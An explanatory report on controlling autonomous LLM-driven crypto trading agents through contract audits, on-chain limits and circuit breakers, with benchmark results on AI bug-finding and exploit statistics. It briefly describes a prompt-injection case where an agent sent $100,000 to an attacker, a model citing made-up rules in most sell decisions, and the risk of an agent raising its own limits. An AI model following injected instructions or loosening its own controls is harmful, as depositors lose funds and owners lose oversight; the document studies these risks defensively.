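# Smart-contract audits and circuit breakers as risk controls for autonomous on-chain agents

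## How an autonomous on-chain agent works

An autonomous on-chain agent is a program that chooses and sends blockchain transactions without a person approving each one. A learned model, most often a large language model, typically makes the choices. The owner gives the program money and a mandate, such as earning interest on dollars or trading a short list of tokens, and the program then lends, swaps and moves the money at any hour. Owners rely on two controls to limit the damage from bad decisions. One is the audit, a time-limited outside review of a fixed version of code that ends in a report of findings. For an agent, that code is the set of contracts through which it acts. The other is the circuit breaker, a mechanism that stops or slows activity when a stated condition holds.

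Many products sold as autonomous on-chain agents are less autonomous than this. In *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) hand-picked ten projects from more than 1,900 crypto projects with an AI label and found that only three traded pooled funds. Because the sample was hand-picked, this proportion is not an estimate for the whole market. Even for projects with public addresses, they could not establish whether a model or a person had started a given trade, because the ledger records an account's trades but not who or what initiated them.

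A better-documented case is DX Terminal Pro, a trading event on the blockchain Base. Users funded 3,505 vaults with real ether, and for 21 days only language-model agents could choose the ordinary trades. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), who ran the event, describe it in unusual detail in *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*. Their involvement is a reason to rely more on their description of how the system worked than on their assessment of its reliability.

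### Ledgers, contracts and loans

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together. A transaction is a signed instruction to change the ledger by paying an address or calling a program. The computers gather waiting transactions into blocks and append the blocks in order. A block becomes final after seconds or minutes, depending on the chain. Removing it would then require controlling so much of the network that users treat removal as impossible.

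A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds assets and runs exactly as written when a transaction calls it. If a check inside the contract fails, the whole transaction reverts, leaving the ledger unchanged except for the fee. A signing key is a secret number that authorises transactions from an address, and a wallet is the software or device that keeps keys and signs with them. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works, treats signing authority as a bearer asset because anyone who has the key controls the money, whereas a key for an ordinary web service usually has a defined scope. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that this arrangement is a poor fit for an autonomous agent. The usual remedy is a smart account, a contract that holds the money and whose code determines what each key may do.

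Decentralised finance (DeFi) protocols are sets of smart contracts that offer a financial service such as lending or exchange. On a common kind of exchange, a contract holds a pool of two tokens and derives the price from the ratio between them, so each purchase raises the price the buyer pays. Slippage is the difference between the reference price and the price at which a trade executes.

In a lending protocol, the borrower first deposits collateral worth more than the loan. Suppose the protocol requires collateral worth at least 125% of the debt, and somebody borrows $100 against $150 of ether. If the ether's value falls below $125, outsiders may repay the debt and take collateral at a discount, in a forced sale called liquidation. If the value falls below $100 before anyone does so, the protocol has bad debt, a loan whose collateral is worth less than the borrower owes.

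A smart contract cannot directly access prices outside the chain. An oracle is a service that supplies it with outside data, usually prices, and liquidations and slippage checks often depend on that data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) notes that an oracle can guarantee that data came from a particular source, but not that the source was right.

### One decision through the stack

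For example, depositors might pool 10 million dollars in a vault, a contract that holds their funds for an agent to manage. The agent may make up to 20 transactions a day on three approved venues (say two lending protocols and an exchange), each moving at most 200,000 dollars with no more than 0.5% slippage. These four rules are contract-enforced limits, which a smart contract checks on every agent transaction, whatever the model decided. The agent might then swap 200,000 dollars of a stablecoin, a token that tracks the dollar, for ether.

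| Stage | What happens to the swap | Fixed code or learned | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Programs collect prices, balances, messages and recent trades into a prompt | Fixed code, though outsiders may write some of the text | Operator's servers |
| Model | The model proposes buying ether for 200,000 dollars | Learned | Off-chain servers |
| Tool layer | Software turns the proposal into a transaction with an address, an amount and a minimum output | Fixed code | Operator's servers |
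| Signing key | A signer authorises the transaction | Fixed code | Operator's or wallet company's servers |
| Smart account | The contract compares the transaction with the limits | Fixed code | On-chain |
| DeFi protocol | The exchange takes the stablecoins and pays out ether | Fixed code | On-chain |

The model runs off-chain because the network's computers repeat a contract's work, and repeating a large model's arithmetic that many times would take far too much computation. In DX Terminal Pro, a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters ran 12 to 15 times an hour for each vault, and every run had to end in exactly one tool call: buy, sell or observe.

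The agent's behaviour depended on the prompt in ways that nobody could have predicted by reading the code. In testing before launch, Barton and colleagues moved one sentence about the 2.3% trading fee from the eighth paragraph of the prompt to the first. The share of reasoning traces that mentioned the fee rose from 3% to 74%, with the same model, wording and market. In other tests, the model cited rules it had made up in 57% of sell decisions, and changes to the prompt reduced this to 3%. Another language model did much of the labelling, so the percentages are rough, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain shifts this large. Strangers may also write part of a prompt, which allows prompt injection, in which a model wrongly follows text placed in its input as an instruction.

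Everything after the model is ordinary software, but some of it is much easier to bypass than the rest. In DX Terminal Pro, an off-chain policy layer rejected malformed calls, invalid tokens and impossible trades before they reached the chain. Separately, the vault contract allowed the operator's key to submit swaps but not to withdraw funds, change the settings or call arbitrary contracts. A thief who controlled the operator's servers could presumably have bypassed the policy layer, but the contract's restrictions would still have applied. The main trust boundary in the stack is therefore between the signing key and the smart account, where depositors go from relying on a model and whoever runs the servers to relying on public code.

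According to its documentation, DX Terminal Pro let users set a slippage tolerance anywhere from 0.1% to 50%. A 50% limit protects very little, even when the system strictly enforces it.

Many smart accounts on Ethereum and similar chains follow the ERC-4337 standard. The agent's software signs a request, a relay called a bundler packs it into a transaction, and a shared contract runs the account's validation code, carrying out the request only if that code accepts it. In the example vault, this code can reject a trade because of its size, its venue or the number of trades already made that day. The slippage rule applies later, during the swap, and reverts the transaction if the output is below a set minimum.

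In a pool that keeps the product of its two balances constant, a purchase of d dollars suffers slippage of d/(x + d), ignoring fees, where x is the dollar value of the pool's holdings of each token. For a 200,000-dollar purchase to stay within a 0.5% limit, x must be at least 39.8 million dollars, so the agent cannot trade at full size in smaller pools of this kind. In a pool with 200 million dollars on each side, slippage on the same purchase is only 0.1%, or about 200 dollars. But pending transactions are often public, and a trader who spots the swap can buy ether just before it and sell just after, which Algithami describes as a sandwich attack. The attacker's profit comes mainly from the victim's slippage allowance. On this trade, about 800 dollars of that allowance remain for an attacker to take before the minimum output stops the swap.

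*Agent-to-Agent Finance* gives reasons not to put every rule on-chain. On-chain controls are easier to see and enforce, but they can be rigid, expensive and too public for institutions. Judgements about whether a counterparty is appropriate, as opposed to merely permitted, also tend to stay off-chain.

### What current products let their agents do

Giza runs agents that spread users' deposits over lending protocols. Yu and colleagues put its size at 30,000 agents and 6.9 million dollars at the end of November 2025, or about 230 dollars an agent. According to Giza's *What are Smart Accounts?*, each user gets a smart account, which grants session keys (temporary keys with restricted powers) to a wallet that the company controls. The wallet can use these keys to call approved functions on approved contracts, within set time windows and amounts, and the user can revoke them at any time. Giza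 includes "transfer" in its examples of approved functions. How well the limits on that function protect a user's tokens depends on who may receive them, and Giza describes no rule about recipients in that document.

*Wallets*, from the trading-agent platform Almanak, describes a smart account that the user owns, with a permission module on top. The agent's key can call only the functions that the user has listed. The user can also restrict the parameters of those calls, and a rule about recipients would be one such restriction. According to Almanak's *FAQ*, every strategy is a Python program, so the part that makes decisions need not contain a learned model.

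MetaMask, the maker of a widely used crypto wallet, keeps an agent's limits outside smart contracts. In the standard mode of its Agent Wallet, the key stays in protected hardware on a server, as MetaMask's *Architecture* explains, and the agent sends requests to the wallet service. MetaMask's *Trading modes* describes two levels of authority. Guard Mode has allowlists for networks, addresses and token recipients, and it caps how much can leave the wallet in any 24 hours. Requests outside these limits need the owner's approval. Beast Mode removes the allowlists and the cap and requires approval only for transactions that look malicious or risky. The allowlists and the cap are in a policy file on the server, so a review of smart contracts would not cover them.

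At least one large manager does not give its agent this kind of autonomy. Gauntlet, which manages risk on more than $1.5 billion of supplied assets, has had an in-house agent, Aria, since early 2026. Aria sorts alerts and drafts code, but *Building Risk-Aware AI Agents for Vault Curation* (He and Chitra, 2026) reports that any change Aria initiates to a production system takes effect only after one or two people approve it.

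### Why a bad transaction stays

A bank can often reverse a payment to the wrong recipient, but a blockchain has no equivalent safeguard. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, attribute this to the lack of a central party with the power to reverse payments. Once the network has agreed on a transaction, nobody can erase it. However, exchanges that convert crypto into ordinary money can block a customer, and some stablecoin issuers can freeze or confiscate tokens. Both remedies depend on a company noticing in time and choosing to act, and a thief can meanwhile swap into a token that nobody can freeze.

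Among the mishaps that Marino and Juels collect, an agent named Lobstar Wilde sent tokens worth $450,000 instead of a $100 tip. Another agent, AIXBT, sent $100,000 worth of ether to an attacker after a command injection attack. The example vault's limits would have stopped both payments. Its $200,000 cap on transaction size would have blocked the mistaken tip, but only its list of approved venues would have blocked the theft.

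### Where the audit and the circuit breaker attach

Because recovery is so uncertain, the most valuable controls are those that work before money moves or while a loss is still growing. An audit is done before money moves. For the example vault, auditors would read the vault contract, the smart account with its four limits and the code that connects to the three venues. They would look for ways around the limits, such as a function that moves money without passing the check or a daily counter that resets too early. The venues are other people's contracts, which usually have their own audits, and the model is not part of any of these contracts.

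If the limits work, the agent can move at most 4 million dollars a day, or 40% of the vault, in 20 transactions of 200,000 dollars each. Moving the whole vault would take 50 transactions, which is two and a half days' allowance. The agent can lose at most 1,000 dollars per trade to slippage, or 20,000 dollars a day, which is 0.2% of the vault.

That last figure assumes a correct reference price. Suppose the oracle's price for ether is 10% too high, and so is the pool's. The agent then pays 200,000 dollars for about 182,000 dollars' worth of ether, and the slippage check passes. Twenty such trades lose about 364,000 dollars, even though no contract has malfunctioned and an audit of the vault might have found no problems.

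A circuit breaker acts on the same path, between one transaction and the next. Its trigger, meaning the condition that sets it off and the code that checks it, might compare two oracles or track the vault's value. When it trips, it might cause a pause, in which the vault contract refuses the agent's calls, or it might stop the operator's servers from signing. Stopping the signing is easier to build but does not stop someone who has stolen the key. The venues may also have breakers, which the vault owner does not control. A breaker's usefulness depends mostly on how fast it trips. In the oracle case, each trade loses about 18,000 dollars, so a breaker that trips after the fifth trade limits the day's loss to roughly 91,000 dollars, while one that waits for a person to respond may not trip until the agent has made all 20 trades.

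## How an audit of an agent's contracts is carried out

An audit begins with the client and auditors agreeing on which code to review. The client provides a commit hash, which identifies one exact version of the code, and both sides list the files in scope. Consensys Diligence's *Metamask Delegation Framework April 2025* (2025), for example, covers a single commit of the contracts that let a wallet's owner delegate limited permissions. The auditors and MetaMask agreed to prioritize checking whether the code worked as intended, even in unusual cases, and whether it contained known kinds of vulnerability. An audit's conclusions apply only to the version the auditors read, so a developer who later changes even one line is running unaudited code.

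The auditors then write a threat model, a list of who might attack the system and what each attacker can already do. For the example vault, the list would include a stranger with no key, a thief with a copy of the agent's key, a dishonest employee of the operator and a compromised venue. It also needs an entry for the agent's own model. Auditors cannot predict what the model will request, but they can assume that the agent's key will sooner or later sign the most harmful transaction the contracts allow. Prompt injection, a bad decision and a stolen key can all produce the same signed request, so this assumption covers all three. Sherlock's *Agentic AI Security Risks in Web3* makes the related point that a prompt can guide an agent's behaviour but is not a control.

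### Reading and testing the code

Auditors usually combine several methods, because each misses things that another may find.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual review | Source code, documentation, answers from the developers | Explained findings, usually with a suggested fix | Problems that need a long sequence of calls, and anything the reviewers had no time for |
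| Static analysis | Source code or compiled code | A list of suspicious patterns, many of them harmless | Mistakes that match no known pattern |
| Fuzzing | Runnable contracts, invariants, a list of functions to call | A sequence of calls that breaks an invariant, or no result | Rare sequences, and rules that nobody wrote down |
| Symbolic execution | Compiled code and a rule to test | Specific inputs that break the rule, or a guarantee up to a set depth | Anything beyond that depth |
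| Formal verification | Code, exact rules, assumptions about outside contracts | A proof or a counterexample | Errors in the rules or the assumptions |

In manual review, auditors read the code line by line, trace every way tokens can leave the contract, and compare what each function does with what it should do. They are also more likely than automated tools to notice a missing rule, because the tools mostly test rules that somebody has already stated.

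A static analyser examines code without running it. Slither, a widely used open-source analyser, can flag a payment that a contract makes before updating its records. That order may permit reentrancy, in which the recipient calls back into the contract before the first call has finished and gets paid twice. But an analyser would not normally flag a cap that a developer mistyped as 2,000,000 dollars instead of 200,000, because both are valid numbers.

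Fuzzers make large numbers of random calls to the contracts and test the invariants along the way. Symbolic execution replaces specific inputs with unknowns. The tool records the condition at each branch in the code, and a solver searches for values that lead to a forbidden result. The vault's size check has only two branches, but loops and calls to other contracts quickly multiply the possible paths, so these tools usually stop after a set number of steps. In formal verification, a prover tries to show that a rule holds for every input and every permitted starting state.

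Sometimes a tool cannot run on the contracts being audited. Abbababa's *Staging Audit Report* (2026), which describes a project's tests of its own escrow contracts, lists the fuzzer Echidna as "Blocked" because it could not handle the way the upgradeable contracts were set up. The team also used mutation testing, in which a tool generated 441 versions of the code with small errors planted in them to see whether the developers' tests would catch them. This is a useful check on the tests, but it does not replace the random sequences that a fuzzer would have tried.

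### Three invariants for the example vault

Both fuzzers and provers need the rules in an exact form. Three would cover much of what the vault's depositors care about:

- The agent makes at most 20 transactions a day, none of them above 200,000 dollars. As a formula, n ≤ 20 and m ≤ 200,000, where n is the number of transactions so far that day and m is the largest of them in dollars.
- The agent can send money only to the approved venues or back to the vault. As a formula, R ⊆ {A, B, C, vault}, where A, B and C are the venues and R is the set of addresses that have directly received the vault's tokens, or the proceeds of its trades, on the agent's authority.
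- Nobody except the owner can change the rules. As a formula, L = L₀, where L is everything that currently constrains the agent (the four limits, the list of administrators and the contract code in use) and L₀ is what the owner last set.

The rule about recipients matters because an approved exchange may let the caller choose who receives the tokens from a trade. Without the rule, an agent could buy ether on an approved exchange, within every limit, and have it sent to a thief.

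Suppose the smart account limits the agent to 20 transactions a day but mistakenly stores the day's count with each session key instead of with the account. If the owner replaces the key at noon, the new key starts from zero and the agent can make another 20 trades. The contract's own counter never passes 20, so a test that relied on it would miss the bug. Auditors using a fuzzer or a prover therefore keep a separate tally in the test code and check that instead.

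A simple fuzzer might choose at random between three actions: a valid trade, a replacement of the key and a jump to the next day. To expose the bug, it would have to make 21 successful trades before the day changed, with a new key somewhere among them. The chance of this is about one in 2 million for each simulated day. Many fuzzers save sequences that reach new parts of the code, but that helps little here because the 13th trade runs the same code as the 12th. Lowering the limit from 20 trades to 2 for the test works better, because about one simulated day in 12 then breaks the rule and the fuzzer would find the bug almost immediately. A long run that finds nothing is evidence that the rule holds, but not proof.

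A prover can start from any state in which the rule holds and apply one function with arbitrary inputs. One such state has a tally of 20 and a new key with its counter at zero. The next trade goes through and raises the tally to 21, which breaks the rule, and the prover returns this as a counterexample without having to simulate the first 20 trades.

Suppose the developers fix the bug by moving the counter to the account. The prover may still return a counterexample that the contract can never reach, such as a state with a tally of 20 and a counter at 5. The auditors then have to state and prove a supporting rule, that the counter always equals the tally. Once they have done so, they have shown that n ≤ 20 holds after any sequence of calls. The proof still depends on its assumptions, for example about how outside contracts behave.

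### Grading, fixing and checking the deployed code

Auditors grade each finding, usually by combining the damage it could do with the likelihood that it will happen. Certora's *Security Assessment* (2025), a review of the contracts behind the yield agent Mamo, uses a grid in which a high-impact problem is medium if its likelihood is low and critical if its likelihood is high. The grades are also partly a matter of judgement. Certora rated a problem with outdated prices as medium where the grid gives low, and a problem with failing withdrawals as medium where the grid gives high. It is therefore better to read the findings than to count them by severity.

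An audit may find no issues, as Nethermind (2025) reported for a set of vault contracts after manual review and automated analysis. That is a good result for depositors, but the contracts may still have flaws that the auditors missed with those methods, and the result does not cover other versions of the code.

The client either fixes a finding or acknowledges it and leaves the code unchanged. The auditors then review the fixes, since new code can introduce new bugs. Developers also tend to add unrelated changes at this stage. When OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed fixes to a set of token-vesting contracts, it also reviewed several changes the client had made to the code in scope that did not correspond to any finding, and found no security issues in them. In a report on a wallet system with session keys, Halborn, another audit firm, disclosed further changes by the client but stated that it had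 not reviewed them, so the report gives depositors no assurance about those changes.

Finally, somebody should check that the deployed contract is the one the auditors reviewed. They compile the final audited commit with the compiler version and settings used for deployment, then compare the result with the bytecode (the compiled instructions) at the contract's address. A few differences are harmless, such as an appended fingerprint of the source files or an address that the developer fixed at deployment. Any other difference needs an explanation. Outsiders cannot make this comparison unless the developer has published the source. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected 541 real attacks and found that 21% of the vulnerable contracts had no verified source.

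A contract can be unsafe even if its bytecode is identical to the audited version. Many contracts are proxies, which hold the money but take their logic from a second contract that an administrator can replace. Limits are also often stored as data, separately from the code, so the example vault's owner could deploy exactly the audited bytecode and then set the cap to 200 million dollars per transaction. The check therefore has to include the current settings, the address of the logic contract and everyone who can change either.

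### What to look for when the caller is an agent

Most of this procedure applies to any DeFi protocol. For contracts that a model can call by itself, auditors also need answers to some more specific questions:

- Which keys does the agent hold? The list should include keys for other purposes on the same server, because anyone who takes over the server may get all of them.
- What may each key call, and does the smart account check the function and its inputs, above all the recipient, as well as the contract?
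- Where does the system enforce the caps and the approved lists: in the smart account, or only on the operator's server?
- Who can change the limits, and how quickly?
- Who can upgrade the contracts? An upgrade may remove every limit at once, so the right to upgrade is at least as powerful as the right to change a limit.
- Who can pause the contracts, who can restart them, and which functions still work during a pause?
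- Which oracles do the limits depend on, and does the contract reject a price that is too old?

Most importantly, the agent must not be able to change its own limits. A cap that the agent can raise gives no protection once somebody has hijacked the agent. Withholding the administrator's key from the model may not be enough. That key might be on the same server as the agent's, the agent's key might be able to appoint a new administrator, or the owner might routinely approve whatever changes the agent recommends. In the example vault, the owner should keep the key for changing limits on separate hardware, and the contract should wait perhaps two days before it applies a looser limit. It can apply a tighter limit immediately.

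Where an agent's limits are enforced also matters. QuillAudits' *Auditing software when the software has a brain* (2026) recommends a fixed policy program between the model and the wallet, so that the model can only propose transactions. This is sensible, but such a check is easy to get wrong. QuillAudits' sample program keeps the running total of spending in memory, so a restart resets the total to zero. It also treats missing slippage as zero and lets the request through.

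Abbababa also found a race condition in its off-chain software that enforced spending budgets. The remaining budget can change after the program checks it but before the program acts, so two simultaneous requests might both pass a check that only one should pass. Ethereum and similar chains process transactions one at a time, so a correctly written counter in the smart account avoids this problem.

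### What published audits covered

Reports on agent products show which of these questions auditors have examined. *Gizatech AVS* (2025), by the audit firm Dedaub, covers Giza's platform when the company had planned its session keys but not yet built them. It describes the platform as a language model plus an infrastructure layer that gives the model tools for creating transactions. Dedaub audited the infrastructure layer but not the model. The layer consists of the network of operators that runs the tools, the on-chain registry of tools and the plugins for users' smart accounts. Dedaub concentrated on attacks and treated correct behaviour in ordinary use as secondary, since it had no full specification of what the software should do.

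Two auditors spent 20 days each on the code and found four critical and five high-severity problems. A user's smart account would execute any function on any contract. The system did not authenticate tasks, so a stranger could start one in any user's name. It also did not check that a tool's transactions went to the account of the person who had invoked the tool, so even a tool that was faulty rather than malicious could have lost another user's money. The published report still marks three of the four critical findings and all five high-severity ones as open. Giza responded to the finding about unrestricted accounts by saying that it planned to introduce session keys.

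Dedaub did not review the model but still found very serious problems, because they were outside the model, in fixed code. Even with a perfect model, a stranger could have submitted tasks as somebody else. The report supports no conclusion about the session keys that Giza describes today, because Dedaub did not review them.

Certora audited Mamo from 20 to 25 March 2025 and listed five files of contract code in scope. Mamo gives each user a contract that splits deposits between two lending services, Moonwell and Morpho. An off-chain program called the backend, which was not on the list, adjusts the split. Certora reported 20 findings, none of them critical or high severity, but several correspond closely to the checklist.

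One finding was that the contract did not check the age of an oracle price before using it to set the minimum output of a trade, so a user might have received too little if the price was outdated. Another was that someone who had taken over the backend could have waited for a user to request an upgrade, registered a malicious version just before it went through, and drained that user's funds. Certora proposed two changes, and the developers accepted one, which lets users specify the version they want. They declined to require a user's signature when the backend registers a contract, because an AI agent may also create contracts through a chat interface, where signatures are hard to obtain.

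Certora also pointed out that pausing Mamo's registry left some functions running, including those for recovering tokens and approving new contract versions. Mamo's developers acknowledged this and postponed a decision. Leaving these functions running may be reasonable, since an administrator might need them to repair the system, but users should know that some functions still work during a pause.

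Halborn reviewed Mamo's contracts twice. In April and May 2025, it assigned one engineer for four days and reported one medium-severity and four informational findings. In December, it spent one day on a second review and reported two low-severity and two informational findings. Both reviews covered only the smart contracts. Mamo tells users that the systems handling their deposits, withdrawals and growth "have been independently verified to work as expected". This goes beyond what the audits covered, because the growth of deposits also depends on the program that decides how to allocate the money.

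The exclusion matters less for Mamo than for the example vault. If Mamo's contracts work correctly, the backend mainly decides how to divide money between two lending services, so a poor decision should mostly cost the user some interest. The example vault's agent can buy volatile tokens, so auditors who exclude its model leave out a much larger source of loss.

Other reports have less to do with agents than their names suggest. OpenZeppelin's *Capx AI EVM Contracts Audit* covers three contracts that create tradable tokens for AI agents, but none of the contracts controls what an agent does. These few reports are not a representative sample, but QuillAudits describes the same pattern more generally. The firm says customers with agent products typically have their contracts audited, while the prompts, the memory and the servers that run the model get no formal review because nobody has an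 established method for it.

### How far AI systems can do the auditing

AI systems can now find a substantial share of contract bugs, but they still miss too many to replace an audit. In February 2026, OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench, a benchmark of 120 serious bugs from 40 past audits. It tests whether AI agents can find bugs, fix them without breaking the contract and exploit them on a private blockchain. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best detection score at launch, finding 45.6% of the bugs. GPT-5.3-Codex led the other two tests, fixing 41.5% of the bugs in one and exploiting 72% of those in the other. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) now lists 117 bugs and an exploit score of 71.0%.

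The detection score measures only how many known bugs an agent finds. OpenAI acknowledges that it has no reliable way to tell whether an agent's other findings are false alarms or real bugs that people missed. This is a major omission for anyone hoping to save auditors' time, because someone has to investigate each false alarm.

OpenZeppelin (2026) criticised the benchmark on two further grounds. Most of the bugs came from public reports that the models had probably encountered in training, so some of their success may have come from memory. It also examined a subset of the bugs and concluded that at least four rated high severity did not work as attacks. In one case, the claimed attack depended on a number wrapping around below zero, which the contract's version of the programming language prevents automatically. OpenZeppelin sells audits, so it has an interest in the outcome, but it gave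 specific technical reasons that others can check.

To reduce the memory problem, Peng, Wu and Zhou collected 22 attacks that happened after the release of every model they tested (*Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, 2026). The best agent found the bug in 13 of the 20 cases they could grade, or 65%. On the original benchmark, the best of their 26 setups scored 47.5%, close to the launch result. The rankings were unstable. A version of Gemini 3.1 Pro with extra tools came second on the original bugs and last on the new attacks.

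For agent contracts, the individual failures are more informative than the averages. None of the 26 setups found either of two bugs in Sequence, a smart wallet. One of these bugs let an attacker reuse part of a signature from a session containing several calls. Only one setup found a bug in Coinbase's smart wallet that let somebody replay an owner-removal instruction on another blockchain, where it could remove the wrong owner. An agent's limits often depend on smart accounts and session signatures like these. Peng and colleagues ran most setups only once, so another run might have caught one of these bugs, but a developer should not rely on that.

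Huang and colleagues made the test more realistic by giving agents access to the historical state of real blockchains. The best overall setup, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex software, scored 37.5% on finding bugs and 23.4% on fixing them. A fix counted only if the original attack failed and past legitimate transactions still succeeded. Many proposed fixes met only one of these conditions. A setup with Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked the attack in 98.9% of cases but preserved all the legitimate transactions in only 1.1%. In the example vault, a fix like that might stop a thief but also prevent depositors from withdrawing.

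GPT-5.5 scored 43.7% on exploiting the bugs, at an average cost of $2.39 per case. In contrast, Peng and colleagues recorded no successful attack in 110 attempts on their newer incidents. The tests were quite different, because Huang and colleagues used newer models and told the agents which function was vulnerable and what type of bug it had. The low cost is still a good reason for developers to scan their contracts before attackers do.

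More recent models do better. In *AI Smart Contract Audit*, Mansouri had AI agents repeat eight completed Dedaub audits without seeing the reports. On the six audits of contracts in Solidity, Ethereum's main language, the median agent found 23% of the serious bugs in June 2026 and 45% about four months later. In the later run, a single prompt to a leading model outperformed the elaborate systems used in June. Across all eight audits, the agents together found 32 of 61 serious bugs, including 6 of the 8 critical ones but only 15 of the 39 medium ones. Mansouri thinks the medium bugs they miss tend to involve business logic, accounting and the protocol's own specification. A vault with limits specific to one agent could easily have such bugs.

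The agents also found 16 serious bugs that the original auditors had missed, two of them high-severity, so human review alone is a poor standard of completeness. Mansouri notes that the audits took place before Dedaub used AI in its own work, so the comparison does not measure what auditors can achieve with AI. The comparison is also small, with one run per agent, and comes from a firm that sells audits. A single prompt cost about 13 to 22 dollars per 10,000 lines of code, compared with about 756 dollars for the most elaborate system.

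Running more than one model seems worthwhile. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws* reports that when a security firm had three leading models inspect the same open-source packages, 100 of the 121 potential flaws were each flagged by only one model. The packages were not smart contracts, and many of the potential flaws may not have been real. Still, the result is consistent with Dedaub's Solidity audits, where the agents together found 73% of the serious bugs and the median agent found 45%.

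AI can also help auditors build better tools. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes how the audit firm Trail of Bits prepared to review Miden, a specialised virtual machine with its own programming language and few existing tools. Over six months, AI agents built a code navigator, a decompiler, a static analyser and a formal model of the machine. The tools helped uncover an unchecked input that could have let an attacker forge signatures and steal users' funds. Work on the formal model also produced 95 machine-checked proofs about Miden's core library. Miden does not control trading agents, but similar help from AI could make it affordable to prove rules such as n ≤ 20 for a fairly small vault, if people check that the formula matches the limit they intended.

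## How often audited systems are still exploited

Attackers still steal from audited protocols, though apparently less often than from unaudited ones. Most of the evidence for that difference comes from *SoK* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2022), which covers 181 DeFi attacks and accidents on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain, a blockchain that runs similar contracts. The incidents date from 30 April 2018 to 30 April 2022 and cost at least 3.24 billion dollars. The study is dated, because contracts, auditors and attackers have all changed since.

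### The comparison and its weaknesses

Calculating an exploit rate requires counting the protocols that nobody attacked, which a list of thefts leaves out. Zhou and colleagues therefore took all 1,080 protocols listed on DefiLlama, a site that tracks DeFi, and kept the 776 relevant to the two blockchains. They matched these against their list of incidents and found that attackers had exploited 56. They determined audit status by merging two public audit databases as of 20 June 2022.

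| Group | Protocols | Attacked at least once | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited | 563 | 23 | 4.09% |
| Unaudited | 213 | 33 | 15.49% |

Unaudited protocols were attacked at 3.8 times the rate of audited ones. Zhou and colleagues call this a rough approximation because it rests on only 56 matches. A standard 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 2.3 to 6.3, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. In the same data, 41% of the attacked protocols had an audit.

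Selection bias is a bigger worry than chance. A team that pays for an audit probably also tests its code and guards its keys better. If audits had no effect, and attackers hit 3% of careful teams and 20% of careless ones, careless teams would have to make up about 6% of the audited group and 73% of the unaudited group to produce the two rates. That is a very large difference, so selection probably explains only part of the gap.

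Other biases make audits look worse than they are. Large protocols can afford audits and are also more attractive to thieves. The audit databases date from after the incidents, so a protocol that hired auditors because of a theft may count as both audited and attacked. Age could bias the comparison in either direction, since the rates are not adjusted for how long each protocol had been exposed to attack.

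A database may also list a system as "audited" when the audit covered an older version of the code or a different contract from the one that failed. Zhou and colleagues checked the victims' audit histories by hand and labelled such cases "partially audited", but the comparison of 4% with 15% has no such category.

They also tested whether better-prepared victims suffered less harm, measured by money lost and the fall in the token's price. They found no strong evidence of this (p = 0.21). But the test combined audits with the ability to pause, so it cannot isolate the effect of either. It also included only protocols that had had an incident, so it could not measure how many incidents audits prevent, which may be their main benefit.

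The number of incidents is a poor measure of the money lost. Ten incidents at bridges, which move assets between blockchains, cost 860 million dollars, almost as much as the 868 million lost in fifty incidents at yield protocols. Audits could prevent dozens of small thefts and still hardly change the total loss.

Audits probably made successful attacks on DeFi protocols somewhat less likely between 2018 and 2022. The study does not establish that audits cut the risk by three quarters, and it gives no reason to expect audited protocols to lose less when an attack succeeds.

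### Where the failures were

Zhou and colleagues also sorted the incidents by the layer of the system that failed, and checked 30 audit reports from six firms to see which layers they addressed. One incident can involve several layers, so the incident counts per layer overlap.

| Layer | Typical failure | Incidents, of 181 | Audit reports addressing it, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart contract | Coding mistakes | 77 | 29 |
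| Protocol design | Manipulable prices, unsafe reliance on other protocols | 73 | 19 |
| Auxiliary services | Stolen keys, dishonest operators, faulty off-chain oracles | 56 | 14 |
| Network | Faults in communication between computers | 4 | 0 |
| Consensus | Faults in how the network agrees on the ledger | 0 | 0 |

Contract code was involved in 42% of incidents, protocol design in 40% and auxiliary services in about 30%. Stolen private keys or wallets alone accounted for 22 incidents. Auditors focused heavily on the code, and the average report addressed 35% of the known types of contract failure but only 5% of the types in auxiliary services. Both shares are too low because Zhou and colleagues counted a check only if the report stated it, but auditors probably did cover contract code more fully than auxiliary services.

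The 2026 tallies cannot be used to update the two attack rates because they count thefts but not the protocols that escaped them, though they do show that thefts have not become rare. Bitcoin News' *Chainalysis Flags Critical Blind Spot in DeFi Security* reports that DefiLlama logged about 70 exploits in the second quarter, the highest count for any quarter, with losses of 746 million dollars.

Losses are as unevenly spread across attacks as they were before 2022. BlockSec's *~$7.04M Lost* (2026) counted eight attacks in one week of April that together cost about $7 million. The Record (2026) reported that a single theft from the trading platform Drift cost $280 million, about 40 times that week's total.

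### Five ways an audited system can fail

Auditors can review code that contains a bug and still miss it, as Dedaub's comparison with AI agents showed. In November 2025, Balancer, an exchange whose contracts several firms had audited, lost 100 million dollars by Trail of Bits' estimate.

The exploited bug may be in code that agents use heavily. GiddyDefi, one of the victims in BlockSec's April count, lost $1.3 million because its users' signatures left out some transaction details, including the token and the amount. Anyone auditing an agent's session keys should look for the same mistake.

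Code may also change after the audit. Chainflip, an exchange that swaps tokens between blockchains, introduced a bug when it upgraded a software kit in its 2.1.0 release. According to Chainflip's *Incident Report*, the company shipped a fix, but one broker was still running an outdated release weeks later. As a result, a user's swap went to the wrong address on 11 June 2026. No audit of the previous version could have found this bug, and the fix did not help until everybody had installed it.

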